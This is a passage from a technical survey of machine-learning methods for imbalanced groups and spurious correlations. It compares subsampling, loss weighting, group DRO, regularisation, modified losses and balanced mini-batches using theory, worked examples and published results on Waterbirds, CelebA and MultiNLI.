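Subsampling cuts the majority to 300 examples, leaving 600 in all. A model that relies on the spurious feature must still memorise 300 examples, but one that relies on the core feature now has to memorise only about 95.

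| Training data | Examples to memorise if the classifier uses the spurious feature | If it uses the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| 2,700 majority, 300 minority | 300 | 476 |
| The same, with larger loss weights on the minority | 300 | 476 |
| 300 majority, 300 minority | 300 | 95 |

Subsampling removes majority examples, which the spurious feature classifies correctly. The core feature misclassifies about one in six of them. By this count, the core feature makes fewer errors than the spurious feature once minority examples exceed 16% of the data, well before the groups are equal in size.

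The count is a simplification. It treats every memorised example as equally expensive, ignores examples that are on the correct side but have a margin below 1, and does not allow a classifier to mix the two features. A more exact version is still short. Let $m_i=y_i(w_{\mathrm{core}}x_{\mathrm{core},i}+w_{\mathrm{spu}}x_{\mathrm{spu},i})$ be the margin that example $i$ gets from the core and spurious features. If the noise vectors are exactly perpendicular, the noise features have to make up any shortfall from 1, and the quantity to minimise is

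$$\|w\|^2=w_{\mathrm{core}}^2+w_{\mathrm{spu}}^2+\frac{1}{\sigma_{\mathrm{noise}}^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(0,\,1-m_i)^2$$

Each training example enters the sum once, whatever its loss weight. The sum therefore depends on how many examples each group has, so discarding data can change the result even when reweighting cannot.

For the 3,000 examples above, with $\sigma_{\mathrm{noise}}=1$, the minimum has a spurious weight about 1.2 times the core weight. That classifier misclassifies 58% of new minority examples and 1.4% of new majority examples. On the 600 balanced examples, the spurious feature agrees with the label as often as it disagrees, so its best weight is zero apart from sampling noise. The error is then about 16% in every group, so the minority groups gain far more accuracy than the majority groups lose.

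### The norm bounds and Theorem 1

Sagawa and colleagues proved this kind of comparison for the two pure strategies. Some vector that ignores the core feature fits the training set with a squared length of at most

$$\|w_{\text{use-spu}}\|^2\le\gamma_1^2+\frac{\gamma_2\,n_{\min}}{\sigma_{\mathrm{noise}}^2}$$

while every vector that ignores the spurious feature and fits the training set has a squared length of at least

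$$\|w_{\text{use-core}}\|^2\ge\frac{\gamma_3\,n}{\sigma_{\mathrm{noise}}^2}$$

Here $n_{\min}$ is the number of minority examples and the $\gamma$s are positive constants. The upper bound grows with $n_{\min}$, and the lower bound grows with the size of the whole dataset.

The proof of the upper bound constructs the vector explicitly. A spurious weight of about 1.3 gives every majority example a margin above 1, but can leave minority examples with margins as low as −1.6. The noise features then raise each minority margin by 2.6. Adding more majority examples requires no further correction, provided the spurious feature is precise enough. The lower bound holds because the core feature is so noisy that a constant fraction of all examples falls short of the required margin however large its weight, and the noise features must make up the difference.

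Theorem 1 extends the comparison to classifiers that mix the features. With enough noise features, the max-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least 2/3, with high probability, under these conditions:

- Majority examples outnumber minority examples by at least 2,000 to 1, and there are at least 100 minority examples.
- The core feature is noisy, with $\sigma_{\mathrm{core}}^2\ge1$.
- The spurious feature is very precise, with $\sigma_{\mathrm{spu}}^2\le 1/(16\log(100\,n_{\mathrm{maj}}))$, where $n_{\mathrm{maj}}$ is the number of majority examples.
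- The noise features are not too large, with $\sigma_{\mathrm{noise}}^2\le n_{\mathrm{maj}}/600^2$.

These conditions are extreme. The smallest training set that meets them has 200,000 majority examples and 100 minority examples, and its spurious feature has a standard deviation of at most 0.06. In Waterbirds, the two minority groups together make up 5% of the training set, a hundred times the share that the theorem allows. The proof needs the extreme ratio to show that the max-margin classifier memorises at most one majority example in 200, so it must rely on the spurious feature.

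The theorem also covers small models. With no noise features, weighted training reaches a worst-group error below 1/4 as the sample grows, given the same 2,000-to-1 imbalance, $\sigma_{\mathrm{core}}=1$ and a noise-free spurious feature. Such a model cannot memorise, so the weights force it to use the core feature. The case for subsampling rests on experiments and on applying the same reasoning in reverse, because neither half of the theorem proves that subsampling works.

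### Experiments on imbalance, noise and model size

Sagawa and colleagues tested the argument on synthetic data with 2,700 majority and 300 minority examples. Each input had 100 core and 100 spurious coordinates, and the core coordinates were so noisy that their average had the wrong sign 16% of the time, as in the count above. They fitted group-weighted logistic regressions to random features of these inputs. A model too small to fit the training set had the lowest worst-group test error, 28.5%. The error of very large models levelled off at around 55%, close to the 58% calculated above.

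When they replaced the spurious signal with pure noise, a model large enough to fit every training example had the lowest worst-group error. The same happened when they made the majority and minority groups equal in size. That training set still had 3,000 examples, so the improvement came from balancing the groups, not from having fewer examples to fit. Small models had lower worst-group error than large ones only if the core feature was at least as noisy as the spurious feature. Average test error fell as model size increased in every setting.

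On CelebA, subsampling reversed the effect of network width. With group weights, the narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6% and wide ones had more than 60%. After subsampling, wider networks did better both on average and in the worst group, and a wide network trained on 3.4% of the images reached a worst-group error of 15.1%. The fairest comparison is between the wide networks, since they have the same capacity but their groups were balanced differently. The subsampled wide network also had a lower worst-group error than the best weighted network of any width.

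Subsampling lowered average accuracy. The subsampled network's average test error was 11.1%, about the same as the narrow weighted network's 11.3%, while a wide network trained with plain ERM reached 4.6%. However, the ERM networks misclassified more than half of their worst group at every width.

Subsampling also helped large models on Waterbirds and on the synthetic data. Sagawa and colleagues say it kept 10% of the synthetic data, but their group sizes imply 20% (600 of 3,000 examples). In logistic regressions with 10,000 random features, subsampled models reached a reasonable worst-group error for most L2 penalty strengths between $10^{-9}$ and $10^2$. Weighted models reached one only when the penalty was strong enough to stop them from fitting the training set.

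Increasing model size does not appear to hurt minority groups under plain ERM. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) tested several kinds of image network and BERT, and larger models never did notably worse on the worst group. Larger pretrained models did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, and moving from a ResNet-18 to a ResNet-152 lowered the worst-group error on Waterbirds by about 18%. Without pretraining, model size did not affect worst-group performance.

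The two sets of results are compatible because Pham and colleagues did not train with weights. Sagawa and colleagues also found that ERM performed poorly at every model size, with a worst-group error of about 44% on Waterbirds, only slightly worse than their best large weighted model. Increasing model size removed most of the benefit that weighting brings to a small model. Pham and colleagues' results also suggest that good pretrained features reduce the problem before any rebalancing. The theory leaves out this effect because it treats features as fixed.

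### Does the core feature have to be noisy?

The weakest assumption in the memorisation argument is that the core feature is less reliable than the spurious one. A bird's shape determines whether it is a waterbird, whereas the background is misleading in one training image in twenty. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a core feature might instead be accurate but complex, so that using it requires a parameter vector with a large norm.

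Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, removed the noise. In the simplest version of their problem, with one perfect core feature and one spurious feature, the max-margin classifier gives the spurious feature no weight, so imbalance alone is not enough to make the classifier use it. They then trained a max-margin classifier on many random features of handwritten digits, enough to separate 0–4 from 5–9 perfectly in training, plus one coordinate that imitated a background colour. The stronger the training correlation between colour and label, the lower the accuracy when they reversed that correlation at test time.

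Their explanation again depends on vector length. With many features, separating a few examples takes a shorter vector than separating many. A classifier can use colour to classify most of the majority correctly and use the digit features mainly for the minority. Even without noise in the label information, the numbers of majority and minority examples matter, so there is still a case for removing majority examples.

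Whether a model can memorise at all matters more. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) adapted the model with core, spurious and noise features, making the spurious feature easier to learn by giving it a larger scale. In the simulation, the attribute agreed with the label for 90% of training examples. Without noise features, ERM first learned the spurious feature, then shifted to the core feature to fit the minority examples, and became accurate on new examples from every group. With noise features, it memorised the minority examples and never made that shift. The paper also proves that, in the limit of a large training set and with enough noise features, a linear classifier predicts the attribute of a new example instead of its label.

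This helps to explain why minority examples can be useful to a small model and nearly useless to a large one. They are the evidence against the spurious feature, but a large model can memorise them without revising its general rule.

Experiments on individual neurons suggest that deep networks also memorise minority examples. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that disabling a small set of neurons sharply lowered training accuracy on minority examples but barely changed it on majority examples. To test whether such neurons do harm, *FairDropout* (2025) takes each minority example in a sample and switches off the neurons most critical to that example's prediction. Worst-group accuracy on the test set improved in about 75% of cases. These results do not establish that subsampling works by preventing memorisation.

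### Outliers reach further in a large group

Chaudhuri and colleagues show that subsampling can help even when the model has a single feature and cannot memorise. Suppose two classes have the same shape and are centred at $-\mu$ and $+\mu$, so the ideal boundary is at zero. The max-margin boundary lies halfway between the rightmost example of the left class and the leftmost example of the right class. If the left class is larger, its rightmost example will usually lie further from its centre than the right class's leftmost example lies from its own, which moves the boundary towards the smaller class.

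How far it moves depends on the *tail* of the distribution, meaning how quickly examples thin out away from the centre. Let the left class have 10,000 examples and the right class 100. If both are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the most extreme example lies on average 3.85 from the centre in the large class and 2.51 in the small one. The boundary therefore shifts by

$$\frac{3.85-2.51}{2}=0.67$$

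towards the small class. Subsampling the large class to 100 examples makes the two distances equal on average and brings the expected boundary back to zero.

A uniform distribution has no tail, so its largest example barely changes as the sample grows from 100 to 10,000. On an interval from −0.5 to 0.5, the largest example is on average at 0.490 in the smaller sample and 0.4999 in the larger one. This shifts the decision boundary by only 0.005, or about 0.02 standard deviations. Discarding data therefore corrects almost nothing, and Chaudhuri and colleagues proved that for such distributions it can leave the boundary further from the ideal than keeping everything.

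| Distribution of each class | Most extreme of 10,000 | Most extreme of 100 | Shift of the boundary, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 3.85 | 2.51 | 0.67 |
| Uniform | 0.4999 | 0.490 | 0.02 |

When groups rather than classes are imbalanced, the boundary rotates. Chaudhuri and colleagues place four groups at the corners of a rectangle, with the core feature along one side and the spurious feature along the other. If the outliers of the majority groups reach far enough, they are nearer to the boundary than any minority example. The two majority groups alone then determine the boundary, and because they lie at opposite corners, it tilts towards the spurious feature. If the groups are equal in size, the tilt disappears as they grow. For groups without tails, the boundary approaches the ideal one even if the sizes remain unequal.

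The argument proves that throwing away data can help, but the effects in its examples are small. For the Gaussian classes above with $\mu=4$, the shift raises the error on the small class fourteenfold, but only from 0.003% to 0.04%, which is far less severe than the failures on Waterbirds or CelebA. The rotation is also slight. In Chaudhuri and colleagues' Gaussian example with groups of 10,000 majority and 100 minority examples, their condition holds only if the spurious weight is less than 12% of the core weight. In the earlier memorisation example, the spurious weight was 120% of the core weight. The theory requires classes far enough apart to be separable with only one or two features, and even a slightly misplaced boundary separates such classes well.

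The effects can be much larger in high-dimensional data. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (Lyu, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) studies two Gaussian classes when the number of features is comparable to the number of examples. On new data, the max-margin classifier's scores for each class follow a bell curve. On the training data, they follow the same curve, except that every score that would have fallen short of the margin is exactly at the margin. In a simulation with 10,000 examples, 4,000 features and a 15% minority class, more than half of the minority training examples were shifted to the margin in this way, so the class's training scores looked far better than its test scores.

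Lyu and colleagues found the same pattern in gene-expression data and in features that a pretrained network extracted from images and film reviews. Here the classifier fits a large part of the minority class by adjusting to individual examples, much as in the memorisation argument. They analyse imbalanced classes, not spurious attributes, and the remedy they study changes the margins instead of the dataset.

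### The last-layer test

To test their theory on real images, Chaudhuri and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on each dataset, then trained a new final linear layer on its features, once with the full imbalanced data and once with a group-balanced subsample. They repeated the comparison using only the four directions along which the network's outputs varied most, which captured about 99% of the variance.

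| Dataset and features | Worst-group accuracy, full data | Worst-group accuracy, subsampled | Average accuracy, full data | Average accuracy, subsampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, all 2,048 features | 63% | 88% | 89% | 93% |
| Waterbirds, four features | 66% | 89% | 88% | 94% |
| CelebA, all 2,048 features | 36% | 83% | 95% | 91% |
| CelebA, four features | 40% | 83% | 95% | 90% |

The gains are large even though both versions used the same network features, so the features already contained enough information to do well on the worst group, but the final layer had not used it. Histograms of the four features also showed tails unlike those of a uniform distribution, as the theory requires.

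This supports the tail argument less than it seems to. A linear classifier with four features has very little capacity to memorise thousands of images, so memorisation is unlikely to explain its poor result on the full data. The theory also assumes that the classifier fits the training set, and this one may not have. If it didn't, a simpler explanation is that the average loss gives the minority groups little influence, and any method that balances the loss would help.

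The experiment also compares subsampling only with ERM, not with loss weighting. If the final layer separated the training data and trained for long enough, the comparison would apply to weighting too. Otherwise, weighting might have produced much the same improvement without discarding any images.

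## Make loss weights count: regularisation, early stopping and changed losses

Subsampling CelebA discards 157,222 photographs. Keeping them requires a training method in which the loss weights affect the final model. Penalising large parameters and stopping training early both achieve this by keeping margins small. Changing the loss function can achieve it even when the network fits every example and its margins keep growing.

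### A penalty on large parameters

On separable data, scaling up a separating parameter vector $\theta$ keeps lowering the logistic loss, but by less and less, while an L2 penalty of $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$ grows faster and faster. Training with the penalty therefore converges to a $\theta$ of finite norm that still depends on the loss weights.

How much they matter depends on $\lambda$. In the two-point example with a minority weight of 100, the best intercept is 2.3 at every slope $a$, so the boundary is at $-2.3/a$ and the loss is $20\,e^{-a}$. With a penalty on the slope, training minimises $20\,e^{-a}+\lambda a^2$:

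| Penalty $\lambda$ | Slope $a$ | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7 | 1 | −2.3 |
| 0.17 | 3 | −0.77 |
| 0.0014 | 6.9 | −0.33 |
| 0.000045 | 10 | −0.23 |

The weight is 100 in every row, yet the boundary moves from beyond the majority point at −1 to fairly near the midpoint. Setting the weights to the inverse group shares therefore doesn't by itself determine the balance between groups. One must also search for a penalty over several orders of magnitude, with a training run for each value tried.

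### Group DRO with strong regularisation

Most of the evidence for strong regularisation comes from group DRO, which minimises the highest group loss:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\hat L_g(\theta)$$

Sagawa and colleagues (2019) minimise it with a set of group weights $q_g$ that sum to 1 and change during training. Each step draws an example from some group $g$, computes its loss $\ell$, and makes two updates:

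$$q_g\leftarrow q_g\,e^{\eta_q\ell}\ \text{(then rescale all the weights)},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,q_g\nabla\ell$$

where $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ are step sizes. A group with a high loss gains weight until the model fits it better. The extra bookkeeping changes the running time by less than 5%.

If the network fits every example, all group losses are close to zero and the maximum has nothing left to correct. Sagawa and colleagues therefore compared default training with a strong L2 penalty and with early stopping. Accuracies are percentages:

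| Dataset and regularisation | ERM, worst group, test | Group DRO, worst group, training | Group DRO, worst group, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, default | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong L2 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, default | 41.1 | 100.0 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong L2 | 37.8 | 93.4 | 86.7 |
| CelebA, early stopping | 25.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
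| MultiNLI, default | 65.7 | 99.0 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 66.0 | 83.3 | 77.7 |

Regularisation without rebalancing made the image models worse on their worst group. When a network can no longer fit every example, getting the smallest group wrong adds the least to the average loss. Group DRO changes which errors add the least to the loss. On CelebA, it made no difference to worst-group accuracy under default settings but raised it by 49 percentage points under the strong penalty.

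Which kind of regularisation helped depended on the task. On MultiNLI, a stronger L2 penalty left BERT's worst-group accuracy about the same or lowered it, and only early stopping helped. Group DRO with early stopping reduced average accuracy by 1 to 3 points.

Even a strongly penalised network may carry over less well to new examples from a small group. In the Waterbirds model, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test in the smallest group, but by only 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding a term to each group's loss before taking the maximum:

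$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\Big\{\hat L_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\Big\}$$

With $C=2$, the added term is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training keeps lowering the small group's loss even after it has fallen below that of the others. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points. $C$ also has to be tuned, and a value of 4 on Waterbirds favoured the small groups at the expense of the large ones.

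It is less clear that the weights have to change during training. Sagawa and colleagues proved that for convex losses, under mild conditions, the group DRO solution is also a minimiser of the weighted loss for some set of fixed weights. For non-convex losses, such weights may not exist. In their counterexample, which has two data points, group DRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights gives 1.0. Even when suitable weights exist, finding them is as hard as solving the group DRO problem, and weighting each group by the inverse of its share of the data is only a guess at them.

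The baseline in their experiments used balanced mini-batches, so the comparison does not test loss weights directly. With the penalty and stopping time tuned for each method, the baseline's worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, against 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. Regularisation and equal group shares therefore account for most of the gain over ERM on these two image datasets. On MultiNLI, the baseline reached 64.8%, below ERM's 66.4%, while group DRO reached 77.7%. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that balancing overemphasised the rare group there, since the model fitted that group very closely and the others less well.

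### Stopping while the weights still matter

Early stopping limits the parameters by ending training sooner instead of adding a penalty. In the two-point example, let $t$ again be the number of steps times the learning rate. Stopping at $t=5$, 50 or 500 leaves the boundary at −0.48, −0.33 or −0.25. The stopping time needs tuning, as the penalty does, but this takes only one training run, because one can save the model at intervals and compare the copies on validation data.

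Zhao and Thrampoulidis explain why weights help early in training. They trained a small convolutional network on four classes of MNIST digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Under ERM, the network could tell the two majority classes apart by step 40 and majority from minority classes by step 150, but it began to tell the two minority classes apart only at about step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class size, it made balanced progress on all four classes by step 70, and its test accuracy on the minority classes improved much earlier than under ERM.

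They derive this order by replacing the network with a simpler model, which treats the final-layer features of each training example as free parameters and fits the labels with a squared loss. This assumes that a large network can produce almost any features it needs. The label matrix then splits into distinctions between classes, each with a singular value $\sigma$ that measures how much of the data depends on it. If each majority class has $R$ times as many examples as each minority class, the singular values are $\sqrt R$ for distinctions among majority classes, $\sqrt{(R+1)/2}$ for majority against minority, and 1 for distinctions among minority classes.

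From a very small starting point, gradient descent learns each distinction in a time proportional to $1/\sigma$. Loss weights multiply the speed by a factor $\lambda$, so the time becomes $1/(\sigma\lambda)$. For $R=10$, in the model's time units:

| Distinction | Time to learn under ERM | With inverse-square-root weights |
|---|---|---|
| Between majority classes | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Majority against minority | 0.43 | 0.34 |
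| Between minority classes | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The calculation also shows why the weights should follow the inverse square root of class size. The model learns to distinguish majority classes from one another at a speed of $\sqrt R$ times the majority weight, and minority classes from one another at a speed equal to the minority weight. The speeds match if the minority weight is $\sqrt R$ times the majority weight. Full inverse-frequency weights have a ratio of $R$, so the model would learn the minority distinctions $\sqrt R$ times faster than the majority ones.

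Under ERM, the gap between the times at which the model learns the first and last distinctions, divided by the time of the first, is $\sqrt R-1$, which increases without limit as the imbalance grows. With inverse-square-root weights, this ratio never exceeds $\sqrt2-1$, or 0.41. Training ends at the same point either way, because the model has enough parameters to reproduce every label exactly.

The MNIST run matches the model's predicted order of learning better than its predicted timing. If the network takes 40 steps to tell the majority classes apart, the model predicts about 54 steps to separate majority from minority and 126 to tell the minority classes apart, but the observed figures were 150 and 183. The run used full inverse-frequency weights, so it did not test the square-root rule, although Zhao and Thrampoulidis note that that exponent worked well in earlier experiments. The result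 also depended on which digits were the minority classes. With 0 and 1, which are easier to tell apart than 2 and 3, the weighted network classified the minorities correctly from the start.

The model has classes but no spurious attribute, and it describes only training examples, so the evidence for groups comes from the early-stopping results above. Group DRO did well there and ERM did very badly, so stopping early helps a minority group only if something else has already increased that group's influence.

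### Additive shifts fade, multiplicative factors persist

A penalty or an early stop gives up on fitting every training example. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, instead changed the loss so that a network can fit all its data and still favour the minority. Their vector-scaling loss has three adjustable numbers for each class or group $g$:

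$$\ell_{\mathrm{VS}}=\omega_g\,\log\!\big(1+e^{\,\iota_g-\Delta_g m_i}\big)$$

Here $m_i$ is the margin of example $i$, $\omega_g$ is an ordinary loss weight, $\iota_g$ is an additive shift and $\Delta_g$ is a multiplicative factor. For large margins the loss is close to

$$e^{-(\Delta_g m_i-\iota_g-\log\omega_g)}$$

so a shift fades as margins grow, just as a weight does. The factor multiplies the margin, so its effect grows in proportion.

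Kini and colleagues proved this for linear classifiers on separable data. As the permitted length of the parameter vector increases, the best direction approaches the solution of

$$\min_\theta\|\theta\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad m_i\ge\frac{\Delta_{\mathrm{maj}}}{\Delta_{\mathrm{min}}}\ \text{(minority)},\qquad m_i\ge1\ \text{(majority)}$$

The weights and shifts do not appear in it. The minority gets a wider margin only if its factor is *smaller* than the majority's. If $\Delta_{\mathrm{min}}$ is half of $\Delta_{\mathrm{maj}}$, a minority example needs twice the margin to reach the same loss.

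In the two-point example, a factor of ½ on the minority margin moves the limiting boundary to −1/3, where the minority point is twice as far away as the majority point. The approach to that limit depends on the weights:

| Adjustment for the minority point | Boundary at slope 1 | At slope 10 | At slope 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss weight of 100 | −2.3 | −0.23 | −0.02 |
| Additive shift of log 100 | −2.3 | −0.23 | −0.02 |
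| Factor of ½ | +0.13 | −0.29 | −0.33 |
| Factor of ½ and loss weight of 2 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |

At a slope of 1, the factor alone moves the boundary in the wrong direction, towards the minority point. Kini and colleagues found this to be a general problem. If a model's outputs are all zero when training starts, a factor $\Delta_g$ has the same effect on the gradient as a loss weight of the same size, so a small factor initially reduces the minority's influence. Adding a weight or a shift compensates for this. In the example, a weight of 2 cancels the factor's effect on the gradient and fixes the boundary at −1/3 for every slope. In their simulation with 300 features and 100 examples, combining factors with shifts reduced the balanced error orders of magnitude faster than factors alone.

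Their results on natural images only partly agree with the theory. They trained networks on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which the largest class had 100 times as many images as the smallest. When half of the CIFAR-10 classes were rare, accuracy on a balanced test set was 62.7% under ERM, 67.3% with loss weights, 73.3% with factors, 78.2% with shifts and 79.1% with shifts and factors together. Shifts beat factors in all four comparisons, although in theory shifts lose their effect.

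Incomplete training is a plausible reason. In a related CIFAR-10 run, a network with factors alone had fitted only about 93% of its training images after 200 epochs. When Kini and colleagues continued to 300 epochs, adding shifts to the factors no longer made much difference to balanced accuracy. The figures are also somewhat optimistic, because the settings were tuned on the same balanced test set.

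On Waterbirds, where they trained for 300 epochs, the order of the methods matches the theory. Worst-group accuracy was 68.1% under ERM, 70.1% with shifts, 75.4% with factors and 76.7% with both, though the difference between ERM and shifts is within the variation between runs. They set each group's factor to the ratio of its size to the largest group's size, raised to the power 0.3, without tuning the exponent. This gives waterbirds on land a factor of 0.29. Group DRO alone reached 75.2%, and adding factors raised this to 79.9%. Sagawa and colleagues obtained a much higher 90.5% on the same dataset with group DRO, a strong penalty and the group-size term, although the two papers' training settings differ.

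### A loss with a slower tail

Weights fade under the logistic loss because it decays exponentially. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, kept ordinary loss weights and replaced the exponential tail with a power of the margin:

$$\ell_{\alpha,\beta}(m)=\frac{1}{[m-(\beta-1)]^{\alpha}}\qquad\text{for } m\ge\beta$$

Below $\beta$ the loss can be any function that joins on smoothly and keeps the whole convex and decreasing, such as a scaled logistic loss. With $\beta=1$ the tail is $1/m^\alpha$, and a weight $w$ gives

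$$\frac{w}{m^{\alpha}}=\frac{1}{\big(m/w^{1/\alpha}\big)^{\alpha}}$$

which is the same as dividing the margin by $w^{1/\alpha}$. Under an exponential tail a weight acts as a shift, but under a polynomial tail it acts as a factor. In the two-point example with $\alpha=1$, a minority weight of 4 puts the boundary at −1/3 for every slope above 1.5.

For linear classifiers on separable data, Wang and colleagues proved that gradient descent approaches the direction

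$$\hat\theta_\alpha=\arg\min_{\|\theta\|=1}\sum_i\frac{w_i}{m_i^{\alpha}}\quad\text{subject to}\quad m_i>0\ \text{ for all } i$$

where $m_i$ is the margin under $\theta$. Unlike the formula for the max-margin classifier, this one contains the weights.

The best weights differ from the usual inverse shares. Wang and colleagues analysed two classes with many more features than examples, $\tau$ majority examples for each minority example, and $\alpha=1$. They proved a bound on the test error when the minority weight is about $\tau^3$, which is 1,000 for a 10:1 imbalance instead of the usual 10.

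A rough calculation explains the cube. With so many features, the examples are nearly perpendicular, so the classifier is close to a sum $\sum_i c_i\,y_i x_i$ in which each coefficient $c_i$ determines the margin of example $i$ and barely affects the others. Minimising $\sum_i w_i/c_i$ for a classifier of fixed length gives $c_i\propto w_i^{1/3}$. The two classes then contribute equally to the classifier if $w^{1/3}=\tau$, or $w=\tau^3$.

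In this setting, the weighted polynomial classifier's error can fall to zero as the dataset grows, while the max-margin classifier's error on a balanced test set stays at least 1/8 once the imbalance is severe enough. The theorem assumes two well-behaved clusters and does not include a spurious attribute.

Wang and colleagues then trained networks without regularisation, past the point of fitting every example. One task was to tell 5,000 cats from 500 dogs, with a fifth of the images set aside for validation. The other used 2% of the CelebA training set, with groups of 1,446, 1,308, 468 and 33 images. Weighting had little effect under cross-entropy, the usual logistic loss for networks. Weighting the polynomial loss gave statistically significant gains over weighted cross-entropy on both tasks, and the largest improvement in test accuracy was 9%. Raising the weights to a power increased the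 gains, but training became unstable if the power was too large. Wang and colleagues used a power of 2 on CelebA and 1.5 on the cats and dogs, well below the power of 3 in the theorem.

Early stopping based on weighted validation accuracy improved results with both losses and narrowed the difference between them. The polynomial loss remained significantly better only on cats and dogs.

They also compared it with subsampling, using cross-entropy on the reduced data, and found subsampling "a strong baseline" on both tasks. The tuned polynomial loss was better than or competitive with all the alternatives. Subsampling did well even though it left only 132 CelebA images, 33 per group. It would leave 5,548 on the full dataset, so this comparison is only weak evidence of which method is better there. The comparison also relied mainly on average accuracy on a balanced test set, although the weighted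 polynomial loss had the best worst-group accuracy on CelebA too, among the losses they tried without group DRO.

The comparison also shows how much tuning these losses need. On cats and dogs, the vector-scaling loss reached only 58.6% with settings from its published range. A wider search raised that by 10 points, which put it 2 points ahead of the polynomial loss. The polynomial loss also has settings to tune, the tail exponent $\alpha$ and the power of the weights. Subsampling has no comparable settings, but the learning rate and training length still have to be chosen.

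### Margin rebalancing against subsampling

For overfitting in imbalanced classes, Lyu and colleagues recommend *margin rebalancing*. It requires the minority class to have a margin $\tau$ times as large as the majority's ($\tau$ is now a ratio of margins, not of class sizes), which is the limit that the vector-scaling loss approaches. For two classes and a linear classifier with a free intercept, they show that the solution is a simple correction of the ordinary max-margin classifier:

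$$\hat\beta(\tau)=\hat\beta(1),\qquad \hat\beta_0(\tau)=\hat\beta_0(1)+\frac{\tau-1}{\tau+1}\,\hat\kappa(1)$$

Here $\hat\beta$ is the direction, $\hat\beta_0$ the intercept and $\hat\kappa$ the margin. Only the intercept changes, so one can train once and then move the decision threshold. In the two-point example, $\hat\kappa(1)=1$ and $\tau=2$ give an intercept of 1/3 and a boundary at −1/3.

The best $\tau$ depends on the class shares, the distance between the classes and the number of features per example. For small minority shares $\pi$, it grows roughly as $\sqrt{1/\pi}$. When the minority is extremely rare, rebalancing the margins helps if the classes are a moderate distance apart, where the ordinary classifier misclassifies nearly the whole minority. If the classes are far enough apart, the ordinary classifier already works, and if they are too close, no choice of $\tau$ beats guessing.

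In their review of earlier work, Lyu and colleagues also describe oversampling, undersampling and synthetic data as "typically ineffective for separable data". They support this with a citation, not with their own theory. For oversampling, the claim follows from the max-margin argument because, as Wang and colleagues point out, giving an example an integer weight is equivalent to repeating it, and repeating an example does not change the max-margin classifier. But undersampling can change the classifier because it removes examples.

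Lyu and colleagues' own formulas can test the remark for undersampling. In their simulation with 10,000 examples and a 15% minority, each class centre is 1.75 standard deviations from the midpoint, and the formulas give the following test errors:

| Training | Minority error | Majority error | Balanced error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-margin classifier, all 10,000 examples | 25.1% | 3.1% | 14.1% |
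| The same, with the best margin ratio ($\tau=4.4$) | 10.3% | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| Max-margin classifier, 1,500 examples per class | 11.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |

Subsampling achieves about two thirds of the improvement of margin rebalancing. It is less accurate because it discards 7,000 majority examples that would have helped find the right direction. For class imbalance of this kind, keeping the data and moving the threshold is better.

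Lyu and colleagues study the balanced error over two classes, whereas the CelebA and Waterbirds experiments that favour subsampling measure the error on the worst group in the presence of a spurious attribute. A classifier that relies on the background misclassifies waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Moving the threshold to reduce the errors on one of these groups increases the errors on the other. Both groups improve only if the classifier's direction changes so that it relies less on the background, and a margin ratio between the two classes does not change that direction.

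Margins that differ by group can change the classifier's direction, which is how Kini and colleagues' factors could help on Waterbirds. Lyu and colleagues leave spurious features to future work. In *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error*, Lai and Muthukumar (2024) add a spurious feature to a Gaussian mixture and derive matching upper and lower bounds on the test error of an interpolating classifier with importance weights built into its solution.

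## Rebalance the mini-batches instead of the loss

Loss weighting leaves the make-up of each training batch to chance. On CelebA, about a third of ordinary batches of 128 photographs contain no blond man, and when one appears, the weighting multiplies his loss by 29. Balancing the mini-batches, which many papers call "reweighting", means sampling blond men more often and leaving the loss unweighted.

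### The same average gradient, with different noise

*Why Resampling Outperforms Reweighting for Correcting Sampling Bias with Stochastic Gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) compares the two methods through the gradient of a single random draw. Let $f_g$ be the share of group $g$ in the training data and $a_g$ the share it should have in the loss. For simplicity, suppose every example in a group has the same gradient $\nabla_g$. Loss weighting draws group $g$ with probability $f_g$ and multiplies its gradient by $a_g/f_g$. Balanced sampling draws it with probability $a_g$ and leaves its gradient unchanged. Both methods minimise the same loss, so their gradients have the same average, $\sum_g a_g\nabla_g$.

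The variance is the mean square minus the square of the mean. Since the means are equal, only the mean squares can differ:

$$\text{weighting: }\sum_g\frac{a_g^2}{f_g}\,\|\nabla_g\|^2\qquad\text{balanced sampling: }\sum_g a_g\,\|\nabla_g\|^2$$

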